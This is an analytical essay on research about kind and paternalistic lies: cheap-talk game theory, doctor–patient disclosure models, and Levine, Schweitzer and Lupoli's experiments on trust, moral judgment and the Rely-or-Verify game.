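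Now suppose that half of her colleagues praise everything, the other half never lie, and she can't tell which are which. A bad presentation then has a 50% chance of getting praise, so after a compliment from any of them she should be 75% confident that her presentation was good. She should therefore give a compliment from an honest colleague no more weight than one from a colleague who lies to please her.

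She could learn which colleagues are honest and which praise everything, but this may take a long time. One criticism proves that a colleague is honest, and she can believe his praise from then on. A run of praise makes him seem less honest, though he may just have seen good presentations. If he praises five presentations in a row, and she has no other way of knowing how good they were, the chance that he praises everything rises from 50% to about 93%. His sixth compliment then raises her confidence that the presentation was good only from 60% to 62%.

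Honest people don't seem to communicate well with listeners who are wary of them. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, ran an experiment in which Senders knew that they wanted the same outcome as the Receiver, but the Receiver was wary of them. Most Senders communicated poorly, and many used a strategy that would have been best only if the Receiver had not been wary. Ballyk attributes this mainly to Senders not thinking through how Receivers would respond, and found that prompting them to do so reduced the problem.

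Speakers can also pay to be believed. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), Senders could use money as well as free messages. They preferred free messages, but these tended to lose their effect as the Senders' interests moved further from the Receiver's. Senders with high values to report then began to destroy some of their own money to make their words more credible. A manager who has praised everyone for years may likewise need to back his praise with a promotion.

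### Why exact reports do not survive

So far the colleague's rate of lying has been fixed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what happens when the speaker chooses his words knowing how the listener will interpret them, and she interprets them knowing what he wants. Their model became the starting point for research on "cheap talk", statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check.

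In a standard example, the quality of the employee's work is a number *m* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Her colleague knows *m* and sends her a message, and she then forms an estimate *y* of *m*. She wants it to be accurate, so her loss is (*y* − *m*)². He wants her to think that her work is slightly better than it is, so his loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)², where his bias *b* is 0.1.

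If she took his reports at face value, he would add 0.1 to each of them. Once she knew this, she would subtract 0.1, and he would have a reason to add 0.2. Exact reports therefore never settle into a meaning that both of them can rely on, but vaguer ones can:

1. Suppose he says "weak" when *m* is below some cut *c*, and "strong" when it is above.
2. Her best estimate is the middle of the range: *c*/2 after "weak" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "strong".
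3. When *m* is exactly at the cut, he must be indifferent between the two words, or he would move the cut. The estimate he wants there, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between her two estimates, which gives *c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4.
4. Solving this gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*, which is 0.3.

She then takes "weak" to mean anything from 0 to 0.3 and estimates 0.15, and she takes "strong" to mean anything from 0.3 to 1 and estimates 0.65. By the same reasoning, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4. Three ranges would need widths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which don't fit between 0 and 1. He can therefore use at most two messages, and if his bias were 0.25 or more, he could convey nothing.

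His bad news is again more informative than his good news, because "weak" covers a narrower range. Exaggerating gains him nothing on average, since she allows for it. His average loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if he could commit to reporting *m* exactly and she knew he had. Even by his own standards, he would be better off if he could not exaggerate, but each time he sees a particular piece of work, he is tempted to make it sound a little better.

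Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof that such outcomes exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The model works the same way whatever causes the bias. A listener loses as much information from a colleague who wants her to feel good as from a salesman who wants a commission, if both want to inflate her estimate by the same amount. The model leaves out that a kind speaker also cares if she makes a bad decision because of what he told her.

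### When the speaker cares about the listener's feelings

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, studied the problem for listeners whose beliefs directly affect their wellbeing, such as a patient who is anxious before an operation. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005) describe the model in *New Developments in Physician Agency*. The operation is either low-risk or high-risk, and the patient at first thinks these equally likely. The doctor knows which it is and cares only about her welfare. He can prove what he knows or keep quiet, but he cannot lie.

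Some patients would rather not know. If *q* is such a patient's belief that the operation is low-risk, her feelings while she waits are worth

*h* × *q* − *v* × (*q* − ½)²

where *h* is how much she values hope and *v* is how much she dislikes certainty. Suppose that both are 2. Her feelings are worth 1 if she knows nothing, 1.5 if she learns that the operation is low-risk, and −0.5 if she learns that it is high-risk. Learning the truth averages 0.5, so she would do better if the doctor never told her.

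But when the news is good, a caring doctor tells his patient because it makes her better off, raising her from 1 to 1.5. She knows he would do this, so she takes his silence as bad news. Because he is kind, he can't stay quiet and ends up telling her everything, although she would rather not know and he wants only what is best for her.

This result depends on her knowing that he has the answer. Kőszegi (2006) shows in *Emotional Agency* that if he might not have it, he can conceal bad news by pretending to be uninformed. For example, if every result from 0 to 1 is equally likely and he has the result 80% of the time, he conceals roughly the worst 31% of results. When the patient also has a decision to make, he may conceal moderately bad news but disclose the worst news to stop her from making a serious mistake. Kőszegi's example is a wife who says nothing when her husband is slightly irresponsible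 but is blunt when his irresponsibility threatens the marriage.

The view also depends on whether speakers can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier models into those in which speakers can withhold information but not lie, and cheap-talk models like Crawford and Sobel's. A colleague's opinion of a presentation is cheap talk, because he can't prove what he thinks.

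With cheap talk, a speaker's concern for the listener's feelings can be enough to make his words uninformative. Suppose the colleague cares only about how the employee feels, and has been lying about half of her bad presentations. Hearing "good" raises her confidence that a presentation was good from 60% to 75%, and hearing "bad" lowers it to zero, so he does better by saying "good" every time. Once she realizes this, she ignores his praise and her confidence stays at 60%, even though he has no selfish motive and she has no grievance against him.

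A kind liar might hold back for fear that the listener will act on false praise. Kőszegi's main model includes this fear. A doctor recommends either aggressive treatment, which is right when the prognosis is good enough, or palliative care, which aims at comfort and is right otherwise. The patient then chooses between them. Her wellbeing is a weighted average of the outcome she expects and the outcome she gets, with weight *w* on the outcome she expects. The doctor wants to maximize the same average.

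The doctor can credibly tell the patient almost nothing except which treatment he recommends. If one way of recommending palliative care sounded more hopeful than another, he would always use it, and it would stop sounding more hopeful. He also recommends aggressive treatment too often, because when her prognosis is slightly too poor for it, recommending it does little medical harm and lets her infer that her chances are fair. As a result, she takes less hope from that recommendation.

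An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that every prognosis from 0 to 1 is equally likely, aggressive treatment is the right choice when the prognosis is above 0.5, and the wrong treatment worsens the outcome by the distance between the prognosis and 0.5. Kőszegi's conditions then give the following results.

| Weight on feelings (*w*) | Doctor recommends palliative care below | Average outcome |
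|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Above about 0.57 | No informative advice | 0.375 |

The last column is also the patient's average expectation, because she interprets his advice correctly. The more her feelings matter to the doctor, the worse she feels on average. In the bottom row, his advice is worthless to her. (In the general model this collapse is possible but does not always happen.)

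The doctor's mistake resembles the one Bok described, in which each well-meaning liar ignores his small effect on trust. Each time the doctor stretches a hopeful recommendation to cover a worse case, he makes such recommendations mean less, but he treats the patient's interpretation as fixed when deciding what to say. Bok's argument involved a whole profession, but the same mistake can occur between one doctor and one patient.

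Kőszegi finds that advice becomes almost perfectly accurate when the wrong choice would be extremely harmful. It is also accurate when it reveals nothing about the listener's prospects, as when a manager tells an employee whether new software is worth learning. A listener who knows more can get worse advice. If a patient has heard that doctors hospitalize people only when the results are really bad, her doctor will find it harder to send her to hospital. A public commitment to give the right advice in every case would solve the problem, but people often need an expert because nobody can write the rules in advance.

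This all assumes that the patient sees through the doctor. Kőszegi notes that a patient who takes his advice at face value enjoys hopes that the facts don't support. Her medical outcomes still suffer, but she is better off overall than a patient who sees through him. So on this view, the case against kind lies depends partly on whether listeners discount what they hear.

### Whether listeners discount enough

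Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The Receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9, and earned more the closer it was to the secret number. The Sender earned most if the Receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by a fixed amount, which both players knew. No two students played each other more than once.

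The table compares the observed results with the most informative outcome the theory allows. A correlation of 1 means Receivers' choices tracked the messages perfectly, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

| Gap | Correlation of message and choice: theory → actual | Receiver's average points: theory → actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 110.0 → 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 95.4 → 93.5 |
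| 2 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 87.4 → 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 → 0.54 | 71.6 → 65.8 |

Receivers discounted messages more as the gap grew, as the theory predicts, but not enough when the gap was large. With a gap of 4, a Receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged about 71.6 points, nearly six more than Receivers earned. Some trust was reasonable, because Senders were more honest than the theory predicts. When the message was 5, the secret number averaged 3.25, so the message carried information. But Receivers as a group didn't profit from that information, and they showed no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds.

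When the gap was smallest, Receivers followed the messages slightly less than the theory predicts. This is poor evidence of excessive suspicion, because the difference was not statistically significant and a correlation cannot exceed 1, so any mistake would lower it. In *Cheap Talk Games*, a study in Taiwan, Hsieh and Wang (2016) again found that Senders' messages revealed more than the theory predicts.

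Senders in Cai and Wang's experiment wanted to mislead Receivers for profit, and Receivers knew by how much. Someone who hears a compliment usually has to guess how much the speaker is exaggerating. Romantic partners can learn over years how often the other flatters them, and a user can test whether an AI assistant praises every draft, but strangers have little evidence to judge by.

An experiment by Chung and Harbaugh comes closer to the kind liar, because some of its experts had no selfish bias and the decision makers knew this. These experts still pandered, tending to recommend whatever the decision maker already favoured, and decision makers discounted such recommendations. This wariness may be justified, since Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* that Senders deceived Receivers even when their interests did not conflict.

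The experiments on honesty by Jensen and colleagues suggest that people can also discount too much. Observers greatly overestimated how often someone who checked the consequences first would tell a harmful lie. If the truth is equally likely to help or to hurt, a listener who shared their expectations would think that person's report had about a 64% chance of being true. Given how often people actually lied, the chance was 77%. The listener would therefore discount some true reassurances as well as false ones.

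## Whether the lie or the selfish motive does the harm

Levine and Schweitzer criticize earlier studies for looking only at selfish lies. In some of these studies, people cheated on their taxes, exaggerated their own performance, misreported a random outcome for money or lied to a partner to exploit him. Research of this kind found that lies reduce trust and provoke revenge, but people would probably distrust anyone who had just exploited them, even without lying. Schweitzer himself published one of the criticized studies with two colleagues in 2006.

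Their own first trust-game experiments have the opposite problem, because every liar helped someone. Lying might still have reduced trust in the liars, while their kindness increased it by more. To isolate the effect of the lie, an experiment must also include people who lie selfishly and people who help by telling the truth.

### Separating the lie from the motive

Levine and Schweitzer included all four kinds of people in Study 3a. Each of the 312 participants learned about a Sender who had seen the number 4 and reported it to someone else, truthfully or falsely. Half of the conditions used the payoffs from Study 1a, which made lying altruistic. The other half reversed the payoffs, which made lying selfish and honesty generous. Participants then played the trust game with the Sender for the same stakes as in Study 1b.

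The experimenters used a number because a coin flip allows a double bluff, in which a Sender truthfully reports heads hoping that his partner will disbelieve him and choose tails.

| Sender's motive | Passed after the truth | Passed after a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 47% | 48% |
| Selfish | 26% | 24% |

Overall, 47% of participants passed their money to an altruistic Sender and 25% to a selfish one. Whether the Sender had lied made almost no difference. Levine and Schweitzer conclude that "deception does not harm trust; selfishness does".

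The participants' ratings fit this conclusion less well. On a seven-point scale, they said they trusted liars less than truth-tellers (3.05 against 3.46) and thought them less benevolent (3.89 against 4.36). Levine and Schweitzer found no sign that either difference was smaller for altruistic Senders. Motive still had a larger effect on stated trust than lying did. Altruistic Senders scored 4.07 and selfish ones 2.43, a gap about four times as large as the one between truth-tellers and liars.

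One possible reason people didn't also pass less money to liars is that passing is a yes-or-no choice, which can miss changes that show up on a scale. Someone whose trust falls from 6 to 5 may well pass the money anyway. The study was also fairly small. If about half the participants met a liar, the result is consistent with lying raising or lowering the rate of passing by up to about ten percentage points.

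Under Levine and Schweitzer's explanation, lying itself could also have a small effect. In their analysis, the motive affected passing because it changed how benevolent the Sender seemed. Lying also made him seem less benevolent, so if their analysis is right, it should reduce passing a little. Among participants who had met the same type of Sender, those who found him more deceptive did pass less often. This link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for how benevolent they thought he was. So a lie may reduce even benevolence-based trust, by making the liar seem less kind.

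Study 3b used the coin flip again, with a larger sample of 974 online participants. It added a baseline in which participants knew what the Sender could have earned by lying or telling the truth, but not which he had done. Of those paired with an altruistic Sender, 69% passed their money, compared with 47% at baseline and 25% of those paired with a selfish Sender. Altruism raised trust about as much as selfishness lowered it, so the earlier results cannot be due only to participants punishing hurtful truth-tellers.

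| What participants learned about the Sender | Stated trust | Perceived benevolence | Perceived deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| He helped by lying | 4.68 | 5.25 | 5.17 |
| He helped by telling the truth | 4.71 | 5.15 | 1.51 |
| Nothing about what he did | 3.22 | 4.29 | Not measured |
| He profited by telling the truth | 2.18 | 3.39 | 2.77 |
| He profited by lying | 1.73 | 2.54 | 6.47 |

Kind liars earned as much trust as people who helped by telling the truth. But selfish liars earned less stated trust than people who were selfish but honest, and participants thought them much less benevolent. Levine and Schweitzer suggest that people treat honesty as the default, so someone who lies for personal gain seems to be doing harm more deliberately. On this account, lying matters mainly as evidence of how bad a selfish person's intentions are.

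The last column shows the same pattern. Both types of liar had misreported a coin flip, yet participants thought the selfish liars were more deceptive. They even thought selfish truth-tellers were more deceptive than altruistic ones.

It remains unclear whether people think someone who helps by lying is as benevolent as someone who helps by telling the truth. There was no difference in Study 3b, the largest of the three relevant studies. But in Study 3a, lying lowered perceived benevolence whatever the motive, and participants in the 2014 number game thought a Sender who helped by lying was less benevolent than one who helped by telling the truth.

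### Kind lies, hurtful truths and kind truths

People therefore trust someone who tells a kind lie more than someone who tells a hurtful truth, or someone whose actions they know nothing about. Neither study found that they trust the liar more than someone who tells a kind truth.

A colleague who calls an employee's weak presentation excellent may seem kinder than one who calls it dreadful and walks off. A third colleague might tell her that her argument was sound but that she should cut the middle section before presenting it to a client. He would also show that he cares about her, and she could keep believing what he says.

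The Senders could choose only between a kind lie and a hurtful truth under one set of payoffs, and between a selfish lie and a kind truth under the other. Outside the laboratory, speakers can usually choose which true things to mention and how to phrase them. Adults who watched Brimbal and Crossman's videos gave their best ratings to children who told the truth subtly. A kind lie clearly earns more trust than the truth only when every true answer available would hurt the listener without helping her.

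The baseline in Study 3b doesn't test the effect of keeping quiet, either. Participants didn't know what the Sender had said, which is different from knowing that he had refused to say anything. If the employee asks her colleague how she did and he changes the subject, she will probably assume she did badly, just as the anxious patient takes her doctor's silence as bad news.

### How a lie can count against the liar's motives

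A listener who doesn't know the payoffs has to infer the motive from the lie and from whatever else she knows about the speaker.

A lie is evidence of kindness only if kind people are more likely than others to tell it. Suppose half of the Senders in the coin-flip game are kind, and 80% of kind Senders tell the altruistic lie but only 10% of selfish ones do. Then a Sender who tells it has an 89% chance of being kind (0.8 ÷ 0.9).

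Suppose that kind colleagues falsely praise a weak presentation half the time, while colleagues who only want to avoid an awkward conversation do so 80% of the time. When an employee discovers that her colleague's praise was false, the chance that he is kind falls from 50% to 38% (0.5 ÷ 1.3). These figures are invented, but they show how a lie that many kind people tell can still count against the person who tells it.

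Levine and Schweitzer cite research showing that people sometimes attribute selfish motives to generous acts. *Deception and reciprocity* (Alempaki, Doğan and Saccardo, 2018) cites similar work, in which people gave less moral credit for a generous act if the person who did it had profited. Levine and Schweitzer's Study 2 provides weak evidence of the same effect. A lie that helped someone else raised the liar's benevolence rating by about 1.2 points when he gained nothing and by about 0.7 when he gained 25 cents, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

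Even a lie that costs the liar money may not be kind. In Alempaki and colleagues' experiment, one player chose how many of 10 tokens to give another, and the second player could then lie to the first about a die roll. In one version, a successful lie cost the liar one token and the other player six. Some people still lied to partners who had given them little. People almost never lied when the experimenters had set the amount, so that the partner was not to blame. A listener who knew only that the liar had lost money could not tell such a lie from an altruistic one.

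### Lies based on a guess about what the listener wants

In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) compared two kinds of prosocial lie across seven studies with 2,260 people in total. An unequivocal prosocial lie brings a benefit that both the liar and the listener would recognize, such as extra money. A paternalistic lie is also meant to help, but its benefit is open to dispute, so the liar has to assume that the listener is better off deceived.

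According to Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, most people would agree that it is good for a bride to hear on her wedding day that she looks beautiful, even if it isn't true. They might disagree about saying the same to a friend who is trying on unflattering clothes, since she could choose not to buy them.

In *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, a doctoral dissertation that reprints the paper, Lupoli (2018) treats the difference as a matter of degree. Someone who has discussed with a colleague whether the colleague prefers blunt criticism or encouragement has less to guess about. Ordinary people seem to recognize the distinction too. In a pilot study, 90 people described a lie that someone had told to help or protect another person, and 36% said that the liar had only assumed that lying was best.

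The first experiments used a version of the coin-flip game in which the Sender's message determined which of two prizes the participant would probably get a chance to win. To create paternalistic lies, the researchers paired prizes that people in earlier tests had liked about equally, so the Sender had to guess which one the participant would want. The instructions linked neither prize to any gain for the Sender, and from Study 2 onwards they explicitly ruled out a bonus for him. After learning whether he had lied, participants rated his moral character out of 7.

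| Study | Possible prizes | Rating after a lie | Rating after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (192 people) | A 50% chance of $1, or a 25% chance of $2.25 | 3.62 | 4.94 |
| 2 (189 people) | A $25 gift card for McDonald's, or one for Whole Foods | 3.50 | 5.26 |
| 3 (534 people) | $10 today, or $30 in three months | 3.67 | 5.40 |

In each study, the researchers varied which prize went with the lie, so the gap was not due to one prize being more popular. The gap was also large compared with the effect in Study 3a of the trust paper, where lying lowered perceived benevolence by less than half a point.

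Studies 1 and 3 also included unequivocal lies, which got the participant two lottery tickets for a prize when the truth would have got her only one. These liars received slightly higher ratings than truth-tellers, at 4.54 against 3.99 in Study 1 and 4.70 against 4.50 in Study 3. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one in Study 1 came close. Compared with truth-tellers, then, liars lost much more in ratings when they guessed at what the participant wanted than they gained when the benefit was obvious.

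These ratings measured moral character. Some of the questions were about trust, but the participants never had to risk money on the Sender. The studies therefore show more about whether people see a liar as good and well-meaning than about whether they would rely on him.

### Why people resented these lies

In Study 3, Lupoli and colleagues identified three beliefs that helped explain the low ratings. Participants who had heard a paternalistic lie believed less strongly than those who had heard the truth that the Sender was trying to do what was best for them (by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale). They believed more strongly that he had violated their autonomy (by 1.00 point) and misjudged which prize they wanted (by 1.33 points). Doubt about his intentions accounted for most of the effect that these beliefs explained. However, this kind of analysis can't establish cause, because participants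 who already thought badly of the Sender may have doubted his intentions for that reason.

It seems likely that participants suspected bad intentions behind lies that people usually tell with good intentions. The main experiments could not test this, because a computer played the Sender, but Lupoli also describes a pilot study in which 148 people were Senders. The 44 who lied tended to agree that they had chosen the message they believed was in the Receiver's best interest (5.32 out of 7). Liars may overstate their good intentions, but these Senders had no money at stake, so there is little reason to think that most of them meant harm.

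These results make it harder to attribute the harm to either the lie or the motive alone. When the payoffs showed that the speaker had a good motive, as in Study 3b of the trust paper, the lie did not detectably reduce trust in him. But when the payoffs left his motive unclear, participants treated the lie as a reason to think he meant badly. People don't need a reason to tell the truth about a coin flip, but someone who lies about it presumably has one, and the listener has to guess what it was.

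The objection about autonomy is different, because a listener could accept that the liar meant well and still object to his deciding for her. Participants who got a second lottery ticket because of a lie were no more likely than those who had heard the truth to say that the Sender had violated their autonomy. Those who objected on this ground seem to have minded that someone had made a choice for them that they might have made differently, rather than the lie itself.

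In Study 4, people who were lied to were less satisfied even when the liar had correctly guessed which option they preferred. The researchers asked 223 people in advance whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Later, in the laboratory, the participants learned which bonus they could win and whether the Sender had lied about the coin. Those who had heard the truth rated their satisfaction with the outcome at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 4.65 for those who had heard a lie. The gap was no smaller among people who got the option they preferred, although getting that option affected satisfaction more than honesty did.

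People in Study 4 who got what they wanted didn't mind the lie any less, which doesn't fit well with one of the theories behind the research. Studies of fairness at work have found that people care less about how a decision was made when they like the result. In one of them, unfair procedures did little to reduce employees' commitment to an organization when they were satisfied with outcomes such as their pay, but reduced it much more when they were not. Lupoli and colleagues use this pattern to explain why people accept a lie that clearly benefits them, but it also suggests that getting what they wanted should have made people in Study 4 mind the lie less.

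### Whether it helps to explain the motive

Study 5 tested the effect of a liar saying that he meant well. Some of the 528 participants received a personal note from the Sender along with his report of the coin flip. In the note, he explained that he was just trying to get them the outcome he thought they would want.

Participants could then punish the Sender by taking away up to $10 of a bonus he might win, at no gain to themselves. On average they took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from truth-tellers. The note had no detectable effect on these amounts or on how happy and grateful participants felt. It did raise liars' moral ratings from 4.31 to 4.74, but truth-tellers averaged 5.28. Lying also still reduced participants' belief that the Sender had their interests at heart, by 0.66 points without the note and 0.52 points with it.

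The note improved participants' opinion of the liars somewhat, so Levine slightly overstated the result in telling Chicago Booth that they "simply did not believe the word of those who told paternalistic lies". Still, an explanation like this would understandably do little to persuade someone who had been lied to. To judge whether the colleague lied out of kindness, the employee often has to rely mainly on his own account, and she has just learned that he will tell her something false when he thinks it is good for her. Her doubts about his honesty therefore make it harder for him to convince her of his goodwill, even though the two kinds of trust are separate in principle.

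*When Is It OK to Tell a Well-Meaning Lie?* (Greenberg, Levine and Lupoli, 2018) advises people tempted to tell such a lie to consider whether the listener will be better off in the long run, ask what she needs from them and make sure she knows that they have her interests at heart. Study 5 suggests that it is hard to convince her of their good intentions just by stating them. Asking her what she needs looks more promising, because it replaces the guess that makes the lie paternalistic. Levine says that people welcome deception when they have already told the liar that they want it. An employee who says before her presentation that she only wants encouragement afterwards has less reason to resent false praise, though she also has less reason to believe it.

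## What the trust game and the Rely-or-Verify game measure

Nobody makes a claim in the trust game, so it can't show whether people would believe a kind liar. Levine and Schweitzer designed the Rely-or-Verify game to test this, and they based it on everyday decisions about whether to check what someone says.

One of their examples is an employer considering a job applicant. The applicant gains if he exaggerates his experience and isn't caught. The employer can't tell whether he has exaggerated unless she checks, which costs her something, and she loses if she believes a false claim.

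### The moves and the payoffs

The game replaces the applicant's experience with a jar of coins:

1. The claimant knows how much money is in the jar. He tells the listener that the amount is odd, or that it is even.
2. The listener must also report whether it is odd or even, and earns $1.50 if she is right. She doesn't know whether his claim is true.
3. She either relies on his claim or pays 50 cents to learn the true amount.

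| | Listener relies | Listener checks |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Claimant $0.75, listener $1.50 | Claimant $0.50, listener $1.00 |
| False claim | Claimant $1.50, listener $0 | Claimant $0, listener $1.00 |

In the Rely-or-Verify game, the claimant earns the most if he lies and the other player believes him, and the least if he lies and she checks. Checking guarantees her a dollar, so when she relies on him she is betting that dollar that he told the truth.

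### How often calculating players would rely

Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true. Relying earns the listener 1.50 × *p* dollars on average and checking earns her $1, so she should rely if *p* is above two-thirds and check if it is below.

The claimant is gambling too. Let *q* be the chance that she relies. He then earns, on average:

- 0.75 × *q* + 0.50 × (1 − *q*) if he tells the truth
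- 1.50 × *q* if he lies

These are equal when *q* is 0.4. He earns more by lying if she relies more often than that, and more by telling the truth if she relies less often.

The game has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In it, he tells the truth two-thirds of the time and she relies on him 40% of the time. If he always told the truth, she would always rely on him, and he could then earn more by lying. If he always lied, she would always check, and he could then earn more by telling the truth.

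Levine and Schweitzer write in their main text that the claimant is accurate one-third of the time. This appears to be a slip, because their derivation in Appendix B gives two-thirds, and one-third is the chance that his claim is false. If only a third of claims were true, relying would earn the listener 50 cents on average and she would always verify. The slip doesn't affect their results, because they compare them only with the 40% figure.

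Levine and Schweitzer write that perfectly rational, risk-neutral participants would rely 40% of the time. That figure is an odd measure of trust because it depends on the claimant's pay, not the listener's. If a successful lie paid the claimant $3, it would fall to about 18%, even though the listener's payoffs were the same. It also holds only if participants expect exactly two-thirds of claims to be true. A listener should always rely if she expects 70% to be true and never if she expects 60%. The share of people who rely is therefore better understood as a rough count of those who think the claimant is more than two-thirds likely to be honest, with some allowance for people who dislike risk.

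The choice to rely or verify also depends on the price of checking. If checking cost 10 cents, a listener would need to be more than 93% sure of the claim before relying on it made sense. An employer who phones a referee because the call takes two minutes may still trust the applicant a good deal. Levine and Schweitzer used only one price, so their results don't show how much of the checking was due to distrust and how much to its fairly low price. In *Trust, but verify*, a related experiment with 152 people, Goeschl and Jarke varied the price of monitoring in a modified trust game where some players could find out whether their partner had been trustworthy only by monitoring him.

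### How people treat a stranger's claim

Levine and Schweitzer first tried the game on 198 people from a city in the northeastern United States. All of them were listeners and knew nothing about the claimant. Only 31.3% relied on him.

A later experiment suggests that this was slightly too suspicious. In *Who Is Trustworthy*, Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) put 399 online participants in the claimant's position, and 72% told the truth. A listener who relied on all of these claimants would have averaged $1.08, 8 cents more than by checking. That is a small gain for a 28% chance of getting nothing, so a cautious person might well check without thinking badly of anyone.

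After choosing, the pilot participants rated the claimant. Those who had relied on him tended to rate him higher on both integrity (a correlation of 0.52) and benevolence (0.48). These correlations are far too close to show that the game measures one belief rather than the other. One of the three integrity questions also asked whether participants could trust his word, which is nearly the same as asking whether they had just relied on it.

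Levine and Schweitzer say their main study shows that integrity primarily drives the choice. But they report no integrity ratings in that study, so their evidence is how participants responded to what they learned about their partner's past.

### Four kind lies or four hurtful truths

In Study 4, each participant had a partner who had already played the coin-flip game four times as the Sender, each time with a different person. The partner had either lied every time or told the truth every time.

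| Round | Sender's pay after truth → after lie | Receiver's pay after truth → after lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 → $1.50 | $0.25 → $1.00 |
| 2 | $1.50 → $2.00 | $0.25 → $1.00 |
| 3 | $1.25 → $1.00 | $0.25 → $1.00 |
| 4 | $1.00 → $1.25 | $0.25 → $1.00 |

Lying cost the Sender money in rounds 1 and 3 and earned him the same amount back in rounds 2 and 4. If the Receivers followed his messages, he ended up with $5.75 whether he always lied or always told the truth. His four partners got a total of $4 if he always lied and $1 if he always told the truth.

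Of the 457 online participants who passed the comprehension checks, 262 then played the trust game with this Sender and 195 played Rely-or-Verify. The bottom row of the next table adds results from Study 3b and the pilot for participants who knew nothing about their partner's conduct.

| Partner's record | Passed money in the trust game | Relied on his claim |
|---|---|---|
| Four kind lies | 57% | 37% |
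| Four hurtful truths | 40% | 57% |
| Unknown | 47% | 31% |

People were more willing to hand over money to a partner who had told prosocial lies, but less willing to believe that partner's claims. They also said they trusted the liar more than the truth-teller in the trust game and less in Rely-or-Verify. Both effects seem to be real, but with groups of this size the estimates are imprecise. The gap between liar and truth-teller could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 29 points in the trust game, and from about 6 to 34 points in Rely-or-Verify.

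The columns are not directly comparable. In this version of the trust game, a dollar grew to $2.50 when passed, and a partner who shared would return $1.25, so passing the dollar paid off on average only if the partner was more than 80% likely to share. In Rely-or-Verify, the threshold for relying was only two-thirds. The comprehension check for Rely-or-Verify was also harder, and more people dropped out, so the players who remained may have been more careful than those in the trust game.

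### Whether the kind lies lost him any credibility

Levine and Schweitzer conclude that kind lies harm integrity-based trust, and Levine has since said that every lie does. Study 4 supports this if the kind liar is compared with someone who has a record of strict honesty. But he seems to have lost no trust compared with a stranger, since participants relied on him slightly more often than pilot participants relied on someone they knew nothing about. They relied on the truth-teller far more often, so costly honesty clearly increased trust.

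This comparison is shaky because the pilot participants came from one city and the Study 4 participants came from an online marketplace. Even if the two groups were alike, the kind liar's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points below the stranger's to 17 points above it. An unknown partner in Study 4 would have been a much better baseline.

The truth-teller also gave up 50 cents in round 2 to tell a truth that cost the other player 75 cents, and 25 cents in round 4 to do much the same. He had little reason to do this unless he cared about honesty for its own sake or enjoyed hurting people. Few participants can have suspected that he enjoyed hurting people, since they rated his benevolence slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Most honest people never get to show their honesty this way, and a colleague who has given up nothing to tell the truth might get considerably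 less credit for it.

There is reason to think, however, that the lies made people trust the kind liar less than they otherwise would have. In round 1 he gave up 50 cents so that a stranger would get 75 cents more. In Rely-or-Verify, telling the truth to a listener who relies on him costs him 75 cents compared with lying but gets her an extra $1.50, which is a better bargain for a generous person. If she checks instead, he earns more by telling the truth. So if he cares as much about this listener as he did about the stranger, he will tell her the truth, and she should be more willing to rely on him than on someone she knows nothing about. His record is weaker evidence that he would share in the trust game, where he would have to give up $1.25 for her to get the same amount. Yet it seems to have helped him at least as much there as in Rely-or-Verify.

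Participants may have thought that a man who lies so easily for other people would also lie for himself, and this may have cancelled the credit for his generosity. Or they may not have worked through the payoffs. Finding out which would require a partner who had helped people by telling the truth, but in Study 4 all the liars were kind and all the truth-tellers were hurtful. Levine and Schweitzer had criticized this sort of overlap in earlier research and removed it in Study 3.

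### Which doubts the game can detect

In Rely-or-Verify, a false claim always hurts a listener who believes it. The game therefore tests whether people expect someone who has told kind lies to tell a selfish one.

If every lie makes the speaker less credible in general, people should rely on a kind liar less than on a stranger. If listeners discount only remarks he would make whether or not they were true, his kind lies should make no difference here, because a lie about the coins would spare nobody's feelings. The rates of 37% and 31% fit the second hypothesis better, but they don't rule out the first, since his apparent goodwill could be offsetting a loss of credibility.

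The employee wants to know whether her colleague's praise is informative, and she probably isn't worried that he will cheat her. By the formula given earlier, his praise may be uninformative even if he would never tell a lie that hurt her. A game that tested this would have to let the claimant tell lies that please or benefit the listener, then measure how much she believes him. Rely-or-Verify doesn't allow such lies, so it could underestimate how much credibility a kind liar loses on the subjects he lies about.

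### Other reasons to pass, rely or tell the truth

People may also pass money in the trust game for reasons that have little to do with trust. If Player 1 keeps her dollar, her partner gets nothing, so she might pass it to be fair to him even if she doubts he will share. Schilke, Powell and Schweitzer warn in *A Review of Experimental Research on Organizational Trust* that the game may not separate trust from altruism, reciprocity or a dislike of being betrayed, and that small changes in how researchers run it can change what people do.

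Levine and Schweitzer assigned partners at random, so risk-averse people were about equally likely to meet a liar or a truth-teller. Their caution lowers the rate of passing in both groups and can't easily explain the difference between them. Generosity toward a particular partner is harder to rule out, because participants may have liked the kind liar more and wanted him to have the money.

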